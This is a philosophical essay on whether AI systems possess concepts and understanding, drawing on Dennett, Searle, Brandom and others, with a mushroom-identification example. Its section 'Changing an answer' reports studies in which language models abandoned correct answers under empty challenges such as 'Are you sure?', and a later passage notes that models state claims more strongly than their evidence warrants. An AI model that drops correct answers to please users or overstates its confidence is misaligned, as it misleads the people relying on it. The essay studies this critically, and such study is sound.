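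Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers a conclusion must *take* the premises to support it. If this taking is another belief, the "taking condition" leads to the same regress as Achilles's argument with the Tortoise. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers reject such conditions as too intellectual because they exclude unconscious and animal reasoning.

A less demanding test is whether the belief would change if the reason went away. The juror fails this test, because they would still vote guilty if the fingerprints turned out to be someone else's. A mathematician who believed a theorem on a hunch and later proved it passes if finding a gap in the proof would make her less sure. She now believes the theorem at least partly because of the proof. By this test, carrying the 1 is not why Claude believes that 36 plus 59 is 95, since it would give the same answer without that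 explanation. A system does better if it writes a proof, submits it to Lean, and withdraws or repairs it when Lean rejects a line. Its acceptance of the theorem depends on the proof, however it first guessed that the theorem was true.

The test applies to whatever accepts the conclusion. In the work on conjectures, one instance of ChatGPT proposed a solution, and the process accepted it only after a separate instance had checked the calculations. The conclusion therefore depended on good reasons, but those reasons may have belonged to the whole process more than to either instance. Scientific communities are similar, since a physicist may rely on a theorem that only a few mathematicians have checked.

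### Changing an answer

If a model holds an answer for a reason, it should give the answer up when the reason fails and keep it when nothing relevant has changed. Early chatbots did badly at this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged correct answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. In another experiment that year, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that about ten models changed their answers in 46 per cent of such conversations, and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. "Are you sure?" is not evidence about the question, so these models were giving way to pressure.

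Models can also change their answers too rarely. In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues gave models a question, then showed them another model's advice and how accurate that adviser was. Models that could see their own first answer changed it less often than models that could not. Yet when the advice disagreed with their answer, they gave it more weight than the adviser's accuracy justified. A good reasoner would have weighed the adviser's accuracy in the same way whether or not the advice agreed with its first answer.

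These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may resist empty challenges much better. To compare a model with the chimpanzees who gave up on a rattling box, researchers would need two equally forceful-sounding objections: one that undermines the model's reason, as the stone did, and one that doesn't, like the leaf. Mathematics comes close to providing the first kind, because a rejected line shows exactly where an argument fails. In most conversations, the model has to judge for itself whether a user's objection undermines its reason.

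### Which versions models meet

| Version | What it requires | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Allen (reflective, weak) | Detecting some of one's own errors and sorting better as a result | Met within a conversation; doubtful from one conversation to the next |
| Ginsborg (reflective, weak) | A primitive sense that one's response is appropriate | Undecided, since no test separates it from a strong tendency to respond |
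| Davidson (reflective, strong) | Grasping that one's beliefs can be false | Undecided, because it is disputed whether models have beliefs |
| Peacocke (justificatory, weak) | Finding certain inferences compelling because of their form | Probably met for simple logical concepts, with lapses |
| Brandom (justificatory, strong) | Giving and asking for reasons, and answering for what one has claimed | Models can give reasons; whether they answer for their claims is undecided |
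| McDowell (justificatory, strong) | Being able to step back and assess one's own reasons | Met for reasons written out in full; often failed for what actually drives an answer |

The verdict on Peacocke's version depends partly on evidence about how models work internally. According to Millière and Buckner, language models can develop a mechanism for syllogisms that works on any subject, but knowledge of the subject can override it when the conclusion is false. People have the same weakness. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, but nobody takes this to show that they lack the concept ALL.

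Brandom's version is hard to apply because a model can defend a claim at length and then drop it as soon as a user expresses doubt. If a person did this, we would say they had failed to stand by a commitment, which assumes they had made one. The model may never have made one. Better resistance to challenges that offer no reasons would be some evidence that it had, but a model that doesn't remember earlier conversations would still answer for its claims only in a limited way.

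Davidson thought dogs fail his standard because they lack language. A chatbot can explain false belief, apply it to the story about the marble and the basket, and apologise for its own mistakes, so if it fails, it must be because its words do not express beliefs. Some evidence suggests that they don't. Models' answers can shift with the wording of a question, and Millière and Buckner describe methods that seemed to find a representation of truth inside models but did worse than chance when the researchers negated the sentences. But the methods may have been at fault, and people's opinions also change with how a pollster words the question.

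## When does a system that lacks reflection still understand?

A person can have a concept and still understand very little about what it applies to. Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, describe Irina, a woman with a rare neurological disorder that makes her subtract whenever she tries to add two numbers. When asked for seven plus five, she says two. Yet she can say what addition is, and when she answers "two" she is getting a sum wrong, so she must be thinking about addition. Bengson and Moffett call the conditions for possessing a concept "relatively cheap" and compare Irina's grasp of addition to Burge's patient's grasp of arthritis. But if she never gets a sum right, they deny that she knows how to add, because knowing how to add requires reasonable mastery of the concept, which they equate with understanding.

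Having the concept of addition seems necessary for understanding addition, since someone without it could not even get a sum wrong. But understanding a subject also requires seeing how its parts are connected. A person might have the concepts MUSHROOM, POISON and LIVER and not know that some mushrooms destroy the liver. The question is whether a system can grasp such connections without being able to reflect on them.

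### Understanding built from competence

Daniel Dennett argued that a system can understand without reflection. His paper *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) begins with the people who worked as "computers" before there were electronic ones. Many had degrees in mathematics, and all of them knew what arithmetic was. Alan Turing realised that they didn't need to know this. Each step of a calculation depended only on the symbols in front of the person and the person's state of mind at that moment, and a machine could have internal states that did the same job. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, which is a good reason to do it, but the chick doesn't have to know the reason.

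These are examples of competence without comprehension. Dennett also claims that comprehension itself consists of such competences. Living cells are made of parts that are not alive, and he sees no reason why comprehension could not also be built from parts that lack it. If he is right, there must be many cases of partial comprehension between the cuckoo and the mathematician. He thinks that the more competent a machine becomes, the less convincing it is to say that it comprehends nothing. He also thinks that there is no principled way to decide how much people must know to understand their own concepts.

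*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* goes further and claims that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". To challenge this, sceptics need to name a test that a language model would fail. They can often do so. For example, the models that defined slant rhyme went on to misclassify examples of it.

Dennett is more cautious about particular cases than his general argument might suggest. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he recommends initially assuming that an animal, even a chimpanzee, lacks human-level comprehension. He discusses rats that learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food by its smell. Such a rat seems to have a model of what is dangerous, but experimenters can easily trick it because it relies so heavily on smell. This suggests judging how far a competence amounts to comprehension by how many changes of circumstance it survives. A system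 could do well on this measure without thinking about its own thinking.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz also think that understanding comes in degrees, but they look for it in the internal workings of language models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections" and distinguish three levels:

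1. **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that explains them.

A small language model trained on the board game Othello is a good example of the middle level. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes how the model learned to produce legal moves from lists of moves, though nobody told it the rules or described the board. Researchers then trained another program to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they altered the activations to represent a different position,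 the model's moves changed to suit that position. So the model was using something like a picture of the board to produce its moves.

Researchers have found principled understanding in small networks that learn arithmetic. A network may memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly get the new ones right. Its internal workings usually become simpler when this happens. In a well-studied case involving clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two, the network had replaced its stored answers with a procedure that treats numbers as positions on a circle.

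None of these levels requires reflection. The arithmetic network doesn't notice that it has found a rule and can't explain it. It still makes sense to say that the network has grasped something about clock arithmetic that it hadn't when it was memorising answers. But its understanding is very narrow, since it doesn't know what a clock is or why anyone would add hours. A high level on one topic therefore does not imply much understanding overall.

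Beckmann and Queloz add that the more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts. A model might answer one question by applying a principle and the next by repeating a familiar phrase. This makes it misleading to ask whether the model as a whole understands. It also makes a few good answers weaker evidence that the next will be good than they would be from a person.

### The Chinese room

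John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, receiving questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He looks up the symbols in an English rulebook, which tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he still understands no Chinese. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains that Searle was attacking Turing's proposal to use conversation as a test of intelligence, and that he did so by asking readers to imagine doing the computer's work themselves.

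The argument poses the greatest challenge to the discrimination standard, because the person in the room responds correctly to every question without knowing what any of them is about. It also challenges any version of the justificatory standard based only on what a system says, because the person can use the rulebook to give a good reason when someone asks for one in Chinese.

A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand. But to give good answers, the rules would have to keep track of what the conversation was about, much as the Othello model kept track of the board. A person could carry out billions of such steps without knowing what they represented, just as Turing's clerks could have calculated without knowing any arithmetic.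 So Searle is right that someone who follows the rules need not understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the system lacks understanding.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness would not be enough either. Someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs may be fully conscious and draw each sign deliberately without knowing what any of them means. Krzanowski thinks understanding also requires commitment to the content of the signs, sensitivity to error and responsiveness to reasons. He denies that current language models have these, partly because their training rewards them for predicting text. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense could become just as fluent.

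That may be true, but the model that learned from nonsense could not identify poisonous mushrooms. The other model often can, because the people who wrote its training text were describing real mushrooms. Millière and Buckner also warn against the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's training to predict words that it can do nothing else. The training objective explains how the model came to be as it is, but researchers still have to investigate what it learned to do. Krzanowski's requirements are reasonable, but that investigation is needed to determine whether a model meets them.

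### Answering for what one says

Krzanowski's talk of commitment belongs to a tradition that treats understanding as partly a matter of responsibility. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains that, on Brandom's account, anyone who makes a claim accepts a duty to give a reason for it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this account to argue that language models do not really take part in the exchange of reasons. They produce sentences that could be used in such an exchange, but people decide whether to accept those sentences, and only people hold one another to what they have said.

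The philosopher John Haugeland put the objection more bluntly when he wrote that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose a mushroom expert identifies a mushroom as a death cap and then notices that its gills are pink. Death caps have white gills, so she can't accept both the identification and the observation. She looks again, and if the gills really are pink, she gives up the identification. Haugeland thought that nobody could think about objects without this refusal to accept what cannot be so. A system that recorded both "death cap" and "pink gills" and carried on would not be holding its descriptions to any standard.

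Brian Cantwell Smith develops a similar view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation that computers excel at, from "judgment", which requires a thinker to care whether its representations are true to the world. Browning's *Personhood and AI* (2024) connects the issue with personhood, which he takes to involve responding to norms and being culpable for one's actions. He argues that language models are not persons in this sense.

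These views face a difficulty, because people can understand things they don't care about. A doctor who is indifferent to her patients may understand their illnesses perfectly well. Haugeland could answer that she must still care whether her diagnosis is right, and this seems correct. But then the commitment that matters is to accuracy, and a machine might have something equivalent without having feelings. If a system detects that pink gills conflict with its identification, withholds its answer and requests another photograph, it does what the expert did, and it is hard to see why it would also have to feel anything.

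Lasting responsibility also seems unnecessary for understanding. A doctor who forgot every patient overnight couldn't defend today's statements tomorrow, but she could still understand today's case. Her patients would have reason to worry, though, because there might be nobody who could explain her decisions later. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models. When a model states something more strongly than its evidence warrants, readers may use the statement as a premise in their own reasoning, and the model never has to account for the result. This would be a problem even if the model understood everything it said.

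Dennett accepted that comprehension is connected with explaining and persuading, and he recommended Brandom on this subject. But in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, Dennett (2020) distinguishes two ways of going wrong, "naughty" and "stupid". Brandom's norms concern what other people will censure, while Dennett's concern whether something works. Dennett considered his own more basic, because we need evolution to explain why people began to censure one another. On his view, a mushroom classifier can make a mistake even if nobody blames it. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the classifier a thinker, since the cuckoo chick can also do its job well or badly.

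### Inferentialists who include language models

Not everyone who shares Brandom's approach to meaning excludes language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that his theory suits them well because it explains a word's meaning through its relations to other words and claims, rather than starting from a link between the word and a thing. The paper acknowledges tensions between the theory and how models process language.

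Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models already take part in a practice governed by norms. When a chatbot says that the capital of France is Paris, people can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital. They can also challenge the claim, and the chatbot may correct itself. In Leighton's view, the models respond to norms by adjusting and repairing what they say, but they do not own those norms, because they do not treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to.

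This distinction is useful because it separates two things that Brandom's account of assertion combines. Still, it matters what a model is responding to, and the early chatbots that gave in to "Are you sure?" were not responding to a reason.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the whole approach. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Leighton replies that people can use words even if nobody intended them to communicate anything. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, a passer-by can read it and take an umbrella. This is a good reply about meaning, but it does not establish understanding, since the piece of paper, like the photocopier that copied a letter about elms, understands nothing.

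The philosopher Pete Wolfendale defends an intermediate view. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* reports that Wolfendale compares what language models say to rumours. No single person stands behind a rumour, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace where it came from. Wolfendale thinks that current models lack beliefs and intentions, and that people differ from them because people can be asked for their reasons and change their views as a result.

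### If people seldom reflect, why should machines?

An experienced mushroom picker who glances into a basket and says "death cap" probably hasn't reflected on anything. Dennett thought adults use most words in much the same way. They gradually adjust what they mean to match what other people mean, mostly without noticing, and their understanding grows out of this practice. We don't deny that the picker understands mushrooms just because she answered without thinking, so according to the parity argument, we shouldn't deny that a machine understands just because it doesn't reflect.

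The picker could still reflect if someone challenged her. If a friend pointed out that the mushroom had pink gills, she would stop and look again. This ability matters even when she doesn't use it. Her lack of doubt is reassuring only if something odd would have made her doubt, just as a smoke alarm's silence is reassuring only if it would have sounded in a fire. An image classifier that can only print a label can't reconsider its answer when challenged.

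The parity argument also wrongly compares the classifier with a whole person. When a person recognises a mushroom without reflecting, part of her brain does the sorting, and that part cannot reflect either. The classifier is more like that part. We say that the person understands mushrooms, but we don't normally say that her visual system does.

The reply works less well against a language model, which can reconsider an answer when someone challenges it. To be consistent, we should then judge the model as we would a person, by whether it reconsiders for good reasons. If we excuse people for not reflecting on most of their judgements, we should excuse the model too, provided it would respond suitably to a relevant objection.

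It is less clear whether the same system has to be able to both sort and reflect. Suppose a company employs a mushroom expert to review any label that a user disputes. The classifier's inability to reflect may not matter to someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, as long as the expert replies in time. But this doesn't mean that the classifier understands, because by the same reasoning a calculator would understand arithmetic whenever an accountant used it.

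We could instead credit the classifier and the expert together with understanding, as Searle's critics credited the whole room. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely the parts work together. When the picker learns that death caps have a cup-like sac at the base, she starts looking at the base, so her reflection changes how she sorts. If the classifier goes on making the same mistake after the expert overrules it, only the expert understands. The case for treating them as one system is stronger if the company regularly retrains the classifier on the expert's corrections, though the corrections take much longer to have an effect than they do in a person.

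### Brandom's warning

Someone could avoid much of this dispute by adopting a lenient standard, on which the classifier has the concept POISONOUS, or even understands which mushrooms are poisonous. Dummett distinguishes the circumstances in which a concept is applied from the consequences of applying it. Brandom allows the lenient standard, but he extends this distinction to the concept CONCEPT itself and warns that people who apply it in more circumstances must not keep drawing all the consequences it had under the stricter use.

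The following invented argument makes this mistake:

1. The classifier reliably tells poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.
2. Anything that reliably tells poisonous things from others has the concept POISONOUS.
3. So the classifier has the concept POISONOUS.
4. Anything that has the concept POISONOUS knows that poisonous things are dangerous to eat.
5. So the classifier knows that some mushrooms are dangerous to eat.

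Step 2 is true on the discrimination standard and step 4 is true on the justificatory standard, but no single standard makes both true. The argument seems to work only because "has the concept" changes meaning halfway through. The classifier would not object if a user said he was about to serve the mushroom to his children, though someone who accepted the conclusion might expect it to.

A system can fail the justificatory standard and still sort extremely well. If the classifier lacks the concept POISONOUS because it doesn't know what poison does, it would be the same mistake in reverse to conclude that we can't trust it to pick out poisonous mushrooms.

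The mistake is harder to notice with a language model, because the model will say that poisonous mushrooms are dangerous and explain why. When a person gives such an explanation, we can normally infer more about them, for example that they would not recommend eating something they had just called a death cap. With a model, researchers have to test whether such inferences hold. Finding a high level of understanding inside the model, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, does not show that its later answers will be consistent with what it has said.

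### Three ways to judge a mushroom

Suppose someone has picked a mushroom and wants to know if it is safe to eat. They could use an image classifier that labels photographs "poisonous" or "edible", ask a language model that accepts photographs, or ask a friend who is new to mushrooms but has a field guide. In the table, the classifier has done well in tests and the friend is careful.

| | What it or she can do | Which standards it or she meets | What we may conclude about relying on it or her |
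|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Labels a photograph in an instant, but cannot explain the label or do anything else with it | Discrimination, for mushrooms and photographs like those in the tests; neither of the others | It will probably go on sorting similar photographs equally well; we can't assume that it will notice an unusual case |
| Language model | Judges the photograph, describes the death cap, says what its poison does and responds to objections | Weak versions of the reflective and justificatory standards, with lapses; discrimination only if tests with real mushrooms confirm it; strong versions undecided | It can suggest what to check, but a good description is not evidence that it has identified this mushroom correctly |
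| Novice with a field guide | Compares the mushroom with the guide, one feature at a time, and may misread a feature | All three for POISONOUS; for DEATH CAP, she sorts unreliably and relies on the guide for her reasons | We can expect her to throw the mushroom away if she is unsure, but should not trust her to identify it |

The novice understands poison best, since she knows what it would mean for her friend to die of it, but she may be the worst of the three at recognising a death cap. Death caps resemble the edible paddy straw mushroom, and people who know the edible mushroom from home have poisoned themselves by eating death caps. The classifier might save her from this mistake. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, observes that it can be more rational to trust a chatbot than another person, even if widely accepted theories imply that the chatbot's words are meaningless. A system's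 reliability in the relevant conditions can justify relying on it, whether or not it understands.

How reliable a system must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier recognises 99 per cent of death caps. If its users photograph 500 death caps in a season, it will label about five as edible, and eating one can kill an adult. The tests may also have used better photographs than the users take. The sac at the base of a death cap is often underground, so a picture taken from above will miss it, as will a picture of a mushroom cut off at the stem. The classifier will label these pictures anyway, unless its designers have given it a way to decline.

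The language model may know that the sac matters and ask the user to dig up the whole mushroom. This advantage comes from the model's grasp of what counts for and against the identification. But it might ask for the right photograph and then misread it, or change its answer because the user insists the mushroom is fine. Before relying on its answer, we would need to know how often it does each of these things with mushrooms that resemble death caps.

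Understanding is most useful in situations the tests did not cover. Suppose the user mentions that a guest ate one of the mushrooms last night, was ill this morning and now feels much better. The classifier cannot respond to this. A language model that can connect the mushroom with its effects may produce a warning that people with death cap poisoning often seem to recover before their liver fails, and that the guest should go to hospital at once. The novice could find the same warning in her guide, if she thought to look.
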